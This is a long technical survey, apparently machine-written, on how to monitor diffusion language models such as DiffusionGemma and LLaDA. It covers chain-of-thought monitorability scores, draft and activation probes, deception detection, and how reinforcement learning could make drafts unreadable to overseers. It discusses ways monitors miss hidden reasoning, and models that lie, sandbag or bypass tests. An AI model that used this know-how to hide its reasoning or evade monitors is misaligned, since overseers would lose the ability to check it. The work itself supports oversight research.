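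In an intervention test, researchers change part of the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's text if the change affected the model's behaviour. In an example from *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), the user adds a hint to a question, saying they think the answer is 1020 but would like to hear the model's view. If the model answers 950 without the hint and 1020 with it, the hint changed the answer, and a good monitor should notice this from the reasoning. If the model answers 1020 both times, a monitor that attributes the answer to the hint is wrong.

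A process test uses a problem that can be solved in only a few ways, which experts list in advance. For instance, Fermat's little theorem and repeated squaring both show that the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 101 is 1. If the model answers correctly, it presumably used one of the listed methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of that method in the text.

Outcome-property tests start from a fact about the result that researchers can check. For example, if a model's code passes all the automatic tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have bypassed those tests. The monitor looks for signs of the bypass in the model's reasoning.

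### The score

The tests use a score called G-mean squared, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

G-mean² = (true positive rate) × (true negative rate)

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor doesn't flag. The score is the product of the two rates. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which a hint changed the answer, and doesn't flag 90 of 100 in which the hint didn't, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

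Intervention tests need a correction, because the model would sometimes have given the hinted answer anyway and the monitor shouldn't have to flag those runs. *Value Leakage* (2026) writes the correction as

q = [P(hinted answer with the hint) − P(hinted answer without it)] / P(hinted answer with the hint)

corrected true positive rate = min(1, share of hinted answers flagged / q)

Here q is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint could have caused. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 runs with the hint and 15 of 100 without it. Then q is (60 − 15)/60, or 0.75. If the monitor flags 36 of the 60, its raw rate is 0.6 and its corrected rate is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. With a true negative rate of 0.9, the score is again 0.72.

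*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the corrected rate is an upper bound on the share of hint-driven answers that the monitor caught. In the example, the monitor may have flagged 36 of the 45 answers that the hint caused, or 80%. But if 15 of its 36 flags were on answers the model would have given anyway, it caught only 21 of the 45, or 47%.

The score can become meaningless when the hint is weak. Suppose the hint raises the number of hinted answers from 54 to 60, so that q is 0.1. A monitor that flags a tenth of all runs at random will flag about six of the 60, and the correction turns this into a perfect true positive rate. Its true negative rate is 0.9, so it scores 0.90 without using the text at all. This is a good reason to exclude tests in which the intervention hardly affects the model, and it matters for the DiffusionGemma comparison because several tests were excluded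 for this reason.

### DiffusionGemma against Gemma 4

OpenAI's full suite has 24 test environments. Engels and colleagues ran both models on the 12 public datasets and could compare the models on six.

| Dataset | Kind | What the model faces | Compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Intervention | Competition mathematics with a hint | No |
| DAFT | Intervention | Science and mathematics questions with a hint | Yes |
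| GPQA | Intervention | Graduate-level science questions with a hint | Yes |
| GPQA Encoded | Intervention | The same, with the hint in cipher | Yes |
| Memory Advice | Intervention | Stored notes about the user that include demographic details | No |
| Scruples, first person | Intervention | A moral dilemma retold as if it were the user's own | No |
| Scruples, suggest right | Intervention | A user who thinks the person in the story did nothing wrong | No |
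| Scruples, suggest wrong | Intervention | A user who thinks the person did wrong | Yes |
| WMDP Sandbagging | Intervention | A threat of deletion if the model shows knowledge relevant to weapons | No |
| Process AIME Math | Process | Problems that require known theorems | Yes |
| Process GPQA Physics | Process | The same, in physics | Yes |
| Flaky Tools (CharXiv) | Outcome-property | Questions about a chart whose image is missing | No |

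Five of the six dropped out because at least one of the two models didn't react enough to the intervention. The sixth, Flaky Tools, tests whether a model lies about having completed the task. DiffusionGemma never lied, so the monitor had nothing to detect.

On the remaining six, Engels and colleagues conclude that the two models are similarly monitorable. They chart the scores with 95% error bars from bootstrapping (recalculating the score many times on random resamples of the results), but give no figure for the difference between the models. The models could differ even where their error bars overlap. For example, if a dataset had 100 hint-driven answers from each model and the monitor caught 80% of both, the 95% margin on the difference would be about 11 percentage points in either direction.

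The six that dropped out include every test of bias or deliberate misbehaviour (Memory Advice, WMDP Sandbagging and Flaky Tools). The remaining tests are three sets of questions with hints, one test of whether the model gives in to a user's opinion, and two checks for theorems. They are useful for measuring whether the text reflects the model's reasoning, but none involves a model that has a reason to hide what it is doing.

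The opinion test may not be very informative either. OpenAI found very low monitorability on Scruples for its own models. If the same is true of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, similar scores on it would mean only that the monitor did badly on both.

The hint tests may also be fairly easy for monitors. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit nudges with implied ones. In three settings, monitors detected 46, 11 and 42 percentage points more of the changes in behaviour when the nudge was explicit. A sentence that proposes an answer is about as explicit as a nudge can be. The ciphered version is less direct, but the model has to decode it first, and the decoding may well show up in the text.

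It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributed to these scores, because the monitor also read the answer. In OpenAI's tests, monitoring only actions and final outputs worked far worse than monitoring the chain of thought, and *Value Leakage* reports a similar drop when the monitor reads only the reply to the user. Running the same monitor on DiffusionGemma's answers alone would show whether its chain of thought adds as much as Gemma's. This comparison matters most for the process tests, because a worked answer can name the theorem even when the monitor doesn't read the chain of thought.

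### Many canvases and shorter reasoning

Most of what the monitor read resembled an ordinary chain of thought. DiffusionGemma's responses in these tests ran over many canvases, and the reasoning between canvases is autoregressive, which Engels and colleagues give as a possible reason for the similar scores.

So the comparison mainly tests whether retraining Gemma 4 as a diffusion model damaged its chain of thought. The retraining changed how the model attends to text and chooses tokens, which could have made its reasoning garbled or caused it to stop mentioning what influenced it. There is no sign of either problem on these six datasets, which is good news for anyone who wants to monitor long responses from DiffusionGemma in the usual way.

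A monitor that does well on text spanning 20 canvases could still do badly on a short response that fits in one, because within a single canvas the answer can settle before the reasoning.

DiffusionGemma also reasoned more briefly than Gemma 4 on every dataset, which complicates the comparison. Engels and colleagues couldn't equalise the lengths because developers can't set a thinking budget for either model. OpenAI had found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, so one would expect DiffusionGemma to score lower. The two models scored similarly despite this, which looks slightly favourable to DiffusionGemma.

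Newer work suggests that this handicap may be small. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three autoregressive models to reason in fewer tokens and tested them with the same kind of score. In one medical test, the prompt claimed that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer. The trained models acknowledged such influences about as often as before, except when the training had shortened their reasoning very heavily. A model can acknowledge the influence of a suggestion in one sentence, even if explaining the diagnosis may take thousands of tokens.

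Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that where monitorability fell, the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length. If that carries over to diffusion models, what matters is the length of DiffusionGemma's reasoning relative to Gemma 4's on each dataset. It may not carry over, because the models in that study were trained specifically to be brief and DiffusionGemma was not.

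### The two missing tests

Engels and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They suspect that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show, and they list two tests that would address this directly:

- **Reasoning confined to one canvas.** The model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens, and researchers check whether it is still about as monitorable as Gemma 4.
- **A monitor that sees the top intermediate tokens.** Researchers give the monitor the model's leading guesses from the denoising steps, possibly after removing duplicates and tokens similar to the final text, and check whether its score improves.

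They think the second could even make diffusion models easier to monitor than similar autoregressive models. In the "Gold" task, a digit appears in the drafts but not in the finished text, so drafts can at least contain information that the finished text lacks.

Neither test seems to have been published by early December 2026. The closest follow-up is *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning*, which describes its results as support for the finding of high monitorability. But it tested how well the model performs with simplified vectors, and didn't measure what a monitor could detect from the intermediate tokens. *D²-Monitor* (2026) is a monitor designed for diffusion models, but it classifies hidden activations and doesn't read drafts.

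### A direct test of draft monitoring

A single experiment could cover both gaps. It would need questions that DiffusionGemma can answer, with brief reasoning, inside one canvas. Researchers would run the model on each question many times with a hint and many times without one.

The hint should be the correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* explains that a model rarely arrives at a particular wrong answer by itself. If the hint were wrong, a monitor that knew the hint could tell from the answer alone that the model had followed it, and would score well without reading the reasoning.

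The same monitor would then judge every run under four conditions:

| What the monitor reads | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| The finished text | Baseline |
| The finished text and the run's own drafts, in order | Measures what drafts add |
| The finished text and the same drafts, shuffled | Shows whether the order of the drafts matters |
| The finished text and drafts from another run on the same question | Shows whether any similar-looking extra text would have the same effect |

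For the last condition, researchers should pick the other run at random from those with and without the hint. If they always picked one with the hint, its drafts might show the same influence, and the control would hide a real benefit. They should also leave out the last few drafts in every condition, or the monitor could detect that the borrowed drafts lead to a different text.

Some invented scores show how to interpret the results:

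| Finished text only | With own drafts | With another run's drafts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | The drafts contain usable information about this run |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 | The extra text helps, but not because it comes from this run |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | The drafts add nothing that this monitor can use |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The drafts distract the monitor |

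The last row is a realistic possibility. More text doesn't always help a monitor. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, missed more violations with the full chain of thought than without it. The score also has to penalise false alarms, because drafts can cause them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) is a useful template because it also varies what the monitor sees, but its score counts only the hint-driven successes that the monitor flags. A monitor that flagged every run would therefore get a perfect score.

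It would be best to report the two rates separately as well as their product. In the study of implied nudges, some models ignored an explicit instruction but still discussed it in their reasoning, and the monitor counted this as influence. The resulting false alarms lowered the combined score and hid part of the improvement in detection. Drafts could easily cause the same problem, since a draft may contain the hinted answer for a step or two before the model replaces it.

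The monitor's log should include the predicted drafts with their probabilities. Removing every token that matches the final text would make the log much shorter, but it could also remove evidence. Suppose the hint favours option C, and C is the most probable token at the answer position from step 2, while the reasoning is still unsettled. The finished text argues for C and never mentions the hint. The early appearance of C might be evidence that the model used the hint, but the filter would remove it. A shorter log could instead record the step at which each final token first became the most probable, along with any strong candidates that didn't make it into the final text.

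The comparison doesn't need a huge number of runs, because the monitor judges the same runs in every condition. Suppose that, out of 100 hint-driven answers, the monitor catches 15 only when it sees the drafts and 5 only when it doesn't. The drafts then improve detection by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. A few hundred such answers would be enough to detect a fairly modest benefit.

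Researchers could test the effect of the single canvas by giving Gemma 4 the same questions and the same 256-token limit, which would also bring the lengths of the two models' outputs closer together. They could also run DiffusionGemma from left to right, using the same weights. If the finished text were then easier to monitor than the text it writes in parallel, the cause would be how the model generates text, not the retraining.

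Drafts should also be compared with a simpler way of getting more information from a short response. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had done little reasoning the first time. The method works with any model that can hold a conversation, but the model writes this reasoning after it has answered, whereas it produces drafts while answering.

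A null result would need careful interpretation, because existing monitors have probably seen few diffusion drafts. Researchers could first ask the monitor a question that only the drafts can answer, such as which sentence the model considered before it settled on "All for one and one for all". If the monitor can't find that earlier sentence, which was about leaves, its failure on harder questions is weak evidence about the drafts.

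Hints are a mild kind of influence, and DiffusionGemma behaved well on Flaky Tools, so researchers can't just wait for it to do something worse. Engels and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it to reason strategically during the denoising steps and keep that reasoning out of the final answer. Repeating the four conditions on such a model would show whether drafts help a monitor when the model deliberately hides its reasoning from the finished text, and researchers would know what the monitor should find.

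## Detecting problems from hidden activations across denoising steps

A monitor can also bypass the text and read the hidden activations, usually with a probe (a small trained classifier). A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score might mean "harmful" and a negative one "harmless". LLaDA-8B's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe for it has about 4,000 weights and can check every request with almost no added computation.

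In an autoregressive model, each new token adds one vector per layer, and the vectors for earlier tokens don't change. A text diffusion model recomputes the vectors for every position at every denoising step, so a run of 32 steps yields 32 versions of the activations for the whole text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the final hidden states stay highly consistent from one step to the next, so the 32 versions are far from independent.

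### D²-Monitor

*D²-Monitor* is the most detailed attempt to use the whole series of activations. Its developers worked with four masked models: LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, LLaDA-1.5 and the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA-2.0-mini. At each step, they averaged one layer's vectors over all positions into a single vector. They then trained linear probes to classify user prompts as harmful or harmless. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught. The scores are averaged over the two classes, with 100 being perfect.

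A probe that read hidden activations averaged over all denoising steps did better than one that read only the last step in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. It did 0.5 points worse with LLaDA-1.5 on WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts designed to evade safety filters. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the gains for the three smaller models were no larger than the variation between training runs. Averaging can also help just by smoothing out noise, so this is weak evidence that the early steps contain anything the last one lacks.

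The developers got more out of the series by looking at how close the probe came to changing its verdict. The score at step s gives a margin d_s, whose sign is the verdict and whose size is the distance from the dividing line. They call a step a hesitation step if |d_s| is below a threshold τ, and they count such steps:

n = number of steps with |d_s| < τ

Suppose τ is 0.5 and a run has eight steps:

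| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| Hesitation step? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

This run has three hesitation steps. If the operator escalates only runs with more than three, the linear probe classifies this one as harmless by majority vote, since five of the eight margins are on the harmless side. If the limit is two, the system passes the run to a larger probe, which uses only steps 2 to 5, the shortest span that includes every hesitation step. The larger probe is a small neural network, and one version also learns how much weight to give each step. The developers trained the larger probe only on spans chosen this way.

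"Hesitation" is a slightly misleading name, because the margin measures the probe's uncertainty, not necessarily the model's. The number of hesitation steps does predict when the linear probe will fail. F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitation step than on runs with none, and about 30 points lower on the runs with the most. This is partly to be expected, since any classifier makes most of its mistakes near its dividing line. The entropy and confidence of the model's token predictions singled out the hard cases less sharply than the margin did. The developers didn't compare the count with the margin of a single averaged vector, so it is hard to tell how much tracking the margin across steps adds.

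| Model | WildGuardMix: linear probe, last step | WildGuardMix: *D²-Monitor* | ToxicChat: linear probe, last step | ToxicChat: *D²-Monitor* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 88.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 89.5 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 90.4 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 83.5 | 79.8 | 87.4 |

These are F1 scores for the better of the two versions. Much of the improvement on ToxicChat comes simply from using a larger probe. The lead over the best of eight rival probes is 1.4 to 3.5 points. The system uses at most 0.93 million parameters per prompt on average, about 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

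The scores fall sharply on unfamiliar data. After training on WildGuardMix, the monitor scored 72 to 75 on ToxicChat and 67 to 71 on OpenAI-Moderation. It still beat the other probes by 2.7 to 4.3 points, but its developers had tuned its two thresholds on labelled examples from those datasets. They report the full range of results in only one case, where the choice of thresholds changed F1 by up to 3.5 points, so tuning could explain some of the lead.

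They also fine-tuned Llama Guard, a text classifier with about a billion parameters, on the same examples. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, level with *D²-Monitor* on most of the models. When trained only on WildGuardMix, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on OpenAI-Moderation, higher than any of the probes.

Llama Guard did this without reading activations or drafts, because every label describes the user's prompt. The label is settled before the model writes anything and doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. *D²-Monitor* is therefore a useful filter for dangerous requests that takes little compute, since 64% to 88% of the WildGuardMix prompts it escalated were attempts to evade safety filters, compared with 47% of the dataset. It hasn't been shown to detect the model's own plans or lies.

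### When signals appear, and in which layers

To study the model's own work, researchers need labels that describe its output. In *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, an ACL student workshop paper, Chiu and Liu (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer would be correct. They ran LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B for 128 steps and read the activations in every layer at seven points. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5.

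As a control, they also trained a probe on Qwen2.5, the autoregressive model that Dream started from, to predict whether the diffusion models would succeed. Qwen received only the prompt.

| Task | Diffusion models, first step | Diffusion models, best step | Qwen2.5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.74 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.69 |
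| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.76 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.67 |

At the first step the canvas contains only masks, yet the probes already do much better than chance. Qwen does about as well on most tasks without any information about what the diffusion models did, so the early signal mostly reflects how hard the question is. Chiu and Liu also tested this by starting each JSON problem with five random seeds, scoring the runs at the second step and finishing only the most promising one. Accuracy didn't improve, so the probe distinguished hard problems from easy ones without identifying which runs of a problem would succeed.

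The later rise, of 0.08 to 0.11 on mathematics, programs and science, must come from the run itself. By then the canvas contains much of the solution, so the probe may be detecting mistakes that a reader could see. To rule out surface cues, Chiu and Liu trained a classifier on the output's length, its formatting and, for science questions, the letter of the answer. The activation probe outperformed it in seven of eight cases, by 0.12 on average. But that classifier can't check the arithmetic, so this experiment doesn't show how the probe compares with a monitor that reads the working.

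Autoregressive models that reason at length show a similar gradual build-up, although Chiu and Liu, comparing diffusion with a single autoregressive pass, describe it as unique to diffusion. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a linear probe predicted whether the final response would be safe with an F1 of 50 before any reasoning, and between 75 and 80 when given the full reasoning.

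The best layer to probe depended on the model and sometimes on the step. In LLaDA it was usually between layers 22 and 28 of 33. In Dream it was between layers 15 and 25 of 29 for most tasks, but on JSON it moved from layers 17 to 23 early in the run to layers 4 to 7 from the 33rd step on. Chiu and Liu suggest that Dream keeps the organisation of its autoregressive parent when a task requires reasoning and drops it when the task is simple, though they call the evidence correlational. A probe fixed to one layer could lose accuracy partway through a run. For harmful prompts in LLaDA, the choice of layer matters little, since *D²-Monitor*'s scores at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 differed by at most about half a point.

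### Detectors that read probabilities

A third line of work looks for hallucinations, statements that are fluent but false or unsupported. Most of these detectors don't use the network's internal activity. *TraceDet* (Chang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first for diffusion models, learns to pick out the steps where the entropies of the output probabilities are most informative. *DynHD* (2026) compares the whole curve of these entropies with a learned reference curve. *DeMTS* (2026) also uses entropies as its main signal and adds a second series for context. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) does use internal activity, by tracking the attention weights between tokens from step to step.

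All four need training on labelled answers. Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, replaced the trained detector with a formula. At each step they take only the tokens that the sampler is committing at that moment, add up their entropies and give later steps more weight:

TRE = Σ (t / T) · (sum of the entropies of the tokens committed at step t)

where t counts steps up to T. In the pens example, suppose the tokens committed in the three steps have total entropies of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.65, with most of the last figure coming from an uncertain 14. The score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.65 = 0.70. If the model had been sure of the 14 and the last total were 0.05, the score would be 0.10. A higher score means a greater risk that the answer is false.

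Weng and colleagues tested this on three sets of factual and common-sense questions. The table gives the average AUC as a percentage. The last three methods come from work on autoregressive models.

| Detector | What it reads | Needs training? | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRE | Output probabilities | No | 82.7 | 81.1 |
| TraceDet | Output probabilities | Yes | 72.0 | 80.8 |
| EigenScore | Activations, over several answers | No | 63.2 | 69.8 |
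| TSV | Activations | Yes | 59.0 | 65.2 |
| CCS | Activations | Yes | 55.6 | 54.1 |

Here the probabilities perform much better than the activations, whereas Chiu and Liu found that activations outperformed entropy in all eight of their comparisons, by about 0.10 on average. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Chiu and Liu averaged the entropy over all the positions that were still masked. When Weng and colleagues tried the entropy of tokens that remained masked, the AUC for LLaDA fell from 82.2 to 63.9 on one dataset and from 85.6 to 70.8 on another, although it hardly changed on the third. A better entropy score might have greatly narrowed the activation probes' lead. EigenScore, TSV and CCS were also not designed for a series of denoising steps, so their poor results are weak evidence about what LLaDA's activations contain.

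The weighting by step hardly matters. Equal weights give 81.1 instead of 82.2 on the first dataset and the same score on the third. The important part is taking each token's entropy when the sampler commits it.

TRE is really a form of draft monitoring, since calculating it requires only the predicted drafts and their probabilities. It detects only uncertainty, so the score stays low if a model states a falsehood with confidence, as it might when lying. TRE may also fail on DiffusionGemma, where Asaria and colleagues found no link between entropy and correctness on factual questions.

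### Reusing Gemma's tools on DiffusionGemma

Researchers have spent years developing tools to read and edit the activations of autoregressive models. Some of these tools might still work on DiffusionGemma, since it started out as Gemma 4 and text monitors work about equally well on both models. The researchers who ran the letter-shift experiment tested three of the tools on DiffusionGemma.

The early results were discouraging. When the team fed the same texts to both models, the models' activations grew less alike from layer to layer. The further training and the switch to letting every position attend to every other both contributed to this divergence.

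Probes trained on Gemma 4 to recognise 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, nevertheless worked well on DiffusionGemma's activations. Probes trained on DiffusionGemma did slightly better than Gemma 4's own, perhaps because DiffusionGemma's activations separate the concepts more cleanly, or just because it has had more training.

Steering directions from Gemma also largely worked on DiffusionGemma. To make a direction, the team took the average activations for texts that express a concept, such as happiness, and subtracted the average for texts that express its opposite. They added this direction to the activations in layers 9 to 19 while the model continued a neutral prompt, then repeated the process with the direction reversed. A judge who didn't know which text was which then had to pick the one steered towards the concept. This is stronger evidence than the probe results,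 because the directions changed what the model wrote.

The third tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words much as the logit lens does, but first multiplies the vector by a matrix J, which describes how a small change in that layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts and positions:

score of token v = embedding(v) · (J h)

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the logit lens estimates which token the model is about to predict, whereas the Jacobian lens estimates which words the current state will promote in the output. The survey adds that the Jacobian lens works only one token at a time and merely reproduces the output in late layers.

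Lenses fitted to one model largely worked on the other. In a poem, for example, the lens showed the rhyme a line before it was due. In DiffusionGemma, the lens also showed a number at a position before the one where it appeared in the text. A decoded activation in DiffusionGemma may therefore concern text that comes after its position.

An overseer could therefore take probes built for an autoregressive model and expect many of them to work on a diffusion model made from it. LLaDA wasn't made from an autoregressive model, so its overseers would have to train new probes. The concept probes were tested on finished text, and these tests don't show whether a Gemma probe still works early in a block, when most of DiffusionGemma's canvas is random tokens. Results for concepts like clickbait and happiness also provide little evidence about whether probes for deception would transfer.

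### If activations predict better than drafts

If a probe on DiffusionGemma's activations beat the best monitor of its drafts, that would not necessarily mean that the important computation is invisible in the drafts.

In a plain masked model, that conclusion would need more support. Leaving caching aside, the network computes its activations at each step from the prompt and the canvas and nothing else. For a given model,

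I(outcome; activations) ≤ I(outcome; prompt and canvas)

where I is mutual information. The activations can't contain any information about a run that the prompt and the carried draft don't already determine. They can only put it in a more convenient form. The same holds for DiffusionGemma if the log includes the full self-conditioning vectors.

A text monitor can still miss a great deal, because it doesn't have the model's weights. Lies are the clearest case, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested this with two autoregressive models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one was telling the truth. With their reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell them apart. A probe trained mainly on other kinds of falsehood separated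 them with an AUC of 99.5%. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This shows that activations can reveal information that the visible text doesn't, but not that the models used that information when they produced their denials. A probe can detect information in the activations that doesn't affect the output.

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two diffusion models, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, that receive no signal about how far a run has progressed. The probes used the activations at a single position to estimate the share of tokens already unmasked. In LLaDA, they explained more than half of the variance in that share at every layer, and results for Dream were similar.

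To see whether the models use it, Rulli and colleagues changed it. They subtracted the average activation for the current stage of the run and added the average for a different stage:

new h = h − (average h at this stage) + (average h at the target stage)

At layer 29 of LLaDA, editing the activations to make the run look more advanced raised the model's confidence, and editing them to make it look less advanced lowered it. Random changes of the same size didn't consistently raise or lower confidence, and they affected the predictions about half as much. At early layers, the same edit had little more effect than random noise. After an edit at layer 6, probe readings showed that the model had corrected most of the change by the last layers.

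A probe at layer 6 therefore measures the model's progress well, although changing the signal there usually has little effect. The example also shows that activations can encode information that is already visible in the draft, since counting the masks gives the same quantity.

Drafts never show the computation inside a denoising step. For example, a draft that reads "(3 + 4) × 2 =" determines the answer, 14, without showing the multiplication. An overseer needs to know whether the hidden computation is only what a reader would expect from the text, and a probe's score can't establish that.

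### What a fair comparison needs

Hollinsworth and colleagues note that direct comparisons of activation probes and text monitors on autoregressive models have given mixed results. In their tests on agents with secret side tasks, the best probes reached AUCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest text monitors, which were given the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Nobody seems to have compared activation probes with text monitors given a diffusion model's full drafts.

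The labels would have to vary between runs of the same prompt. Researchers could run each prompt with many random seeds, keep the prompts that produce the behaviour in only some runs, and compare only runs of the same prompt. A probe that had only learned which prompts are risky would then score no better than chance.

Both monitors should also have the same evidence and the same training. A probe that reads activations from step 6 should be compared with a text monitor that has the predicted drafts and their probabilities up to step 6. The text monitor also needs fine-tuning on the same labelled runs as the probe, since fine-tuning raised Llama Guard's F1 on ToxicChat from 60.7 to 90.4.

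Chiu and Liu's control with Qwen suggests a further test. Researchers could give a second language model the log of drafts and train a probe on that model's activations. If this probe predicted the outcome as well as a probe on the diffusion model itself, the drafts must have contained the information in a form another model could extract. If the probe on the diffusion model predicted better, that model's activations would contain information about how it processes the text that another model can't easily infer from the drafts.

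Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, propose judging probes by how much they improve monitoring. A probe that scores lower than the text monitor could still be useful if it caught different cases, so researchers should also test the two together.

To test whether probes can detect lies, researchers could adapt the design from *Telling FIBS* and fine-tune two copies of DiffusionGemma to deny having the same goal, when only one of them actually has it. They could then give both copies the same drafts and self-conditioning vectors at every step. Any difference a probe found would have to come from the weights, because the logs would be identical.

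To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to edit that information in the activations and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. They need to do this at several layers and steps, because the model may recover the information from the canvas. If the behaviour continued after they removed the information everywhere, the probe would have found a reliable warning sign but not a cause. If the behaviour stopped, and nothing in the drafts had pointed to it, they would have good evidence that the drafts omit information that matters to the behaviour.

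## How training, design and deployment could weaken or strengthen the channel

The favourable results for DiffusionGemma come from one model after one course of training. Engels and colleagues can't tell whether its transparency comes from its architecture or from Google's training. They warn that extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result could make such a model's states much harder to read. DiffusionGemma had already gone through some reinforcement learning when they tested it, so a moderate amount doesn't seem to make the drafts unreadable.

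### Rewarding only the answer

In *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied outcome-based training to every denoising step at once. Their method, DCoLT, treats the whole series of drafts as one train of thought. The reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The drafts don't have to be grammatical or complete, and the training doesn't directly reward or penalise them.

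The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets a score relative to the group:

A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes every choice in a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If 12 of 16 responses are right, A is about 0.6 for each right response and about −1.7 for each wrong one.

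In LLaDA, each step involves two choices:

P(step) = P(which positions to fill) · P(which tokens to put there)

LLaDA normally uses a fixed rule to choose which masked positions to fill, such as filling those where it is most confident. Huang and colleagues added a small module that learns to make this choice. It gives each masked position a score and draws positions at random, with weights proportional to e^score. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being drawn first are 67%, 24% and 9%.

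LLaDA's accuracy rose from 78.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K and from 39.6% to 59.1% on HumanEval, a programming test. In a separate experiment with 64 steps, training only the new module raised GSM8K accuracy from 47% to 69%, and training the rest of the model as well raised it to 81%. Nearly two thirds of the total gain in that experiment therefore came from learning a better order in which to fill positions.

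Huang and colleagues didn't measure how readable the drafts were, so any effect on oversight has to be inferred. DCoLT removes one protection by dropping the usual practice of training each denoising step separately to recover human text. A token committed at step 3 gets credit for what it makes possible at step 60, even if no reader would guess how it helps. The team also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour.

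LLaDA is partly protected because it can't change committed tokens, so any private code it developed on the canvas would also appear in the finished text. DiffusionGemma can overwrite tokens and passes vectors between steps, so the same training would probably be riskier there.

The examples in the paper are more encouraging, because training made the order in which the models filled in their drafts a better guide to their reasoning. After training, LLaDA tended to write the key numbers and symbols first and words like "of" and "the" later. A smaller model, SEDD, had filled in the easy and hard squares of a Sudoku at about the same time before this training, but learned to fill in the easy ones first.

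But these were mild conditions. For the main LLaDA results, the model wrote 256 tokens in 256 steps, in blocks of only eight positions, so it had little freedom to write out of order. The mathematics training lasted just 140 rounds. Redwood Research suspects that diffusion models reason less legibly than autoregressive ones and expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to widen the gap.

### Rewarding drafts that help

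Training on answers alone can also leave the written reasoning empty. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, a paper later presented at the language-technology conference ACL 2026, describe a LLaDA model trained this way on the Countdown number game. In one response its reasoning consisted of unrelated words, after which it jumped to the wrong answer 92 − 17 − 17. (The correct answer was 92 − 17 − 77.)

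Their remedy is to reward a draft for improving the model's chances. They stop a run at a random step, let the model finish from that draft, and compare its accuracy with what it achieves from a blank canvas:

process reward = (accuracy from the draft) − (accuracy from a blank canvas)

Suppose the model gets three of six responses right from a blank canvas. Each right response starts with a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the model then gets five of six right when it continues from the draft of one of these right responses, that response earns a process reward of 5/6 − 3/6, or 0.33, for a total of 0.83. Only responses that score above the group average can receive the process reward, so the model can't earn it with a wrong answer.

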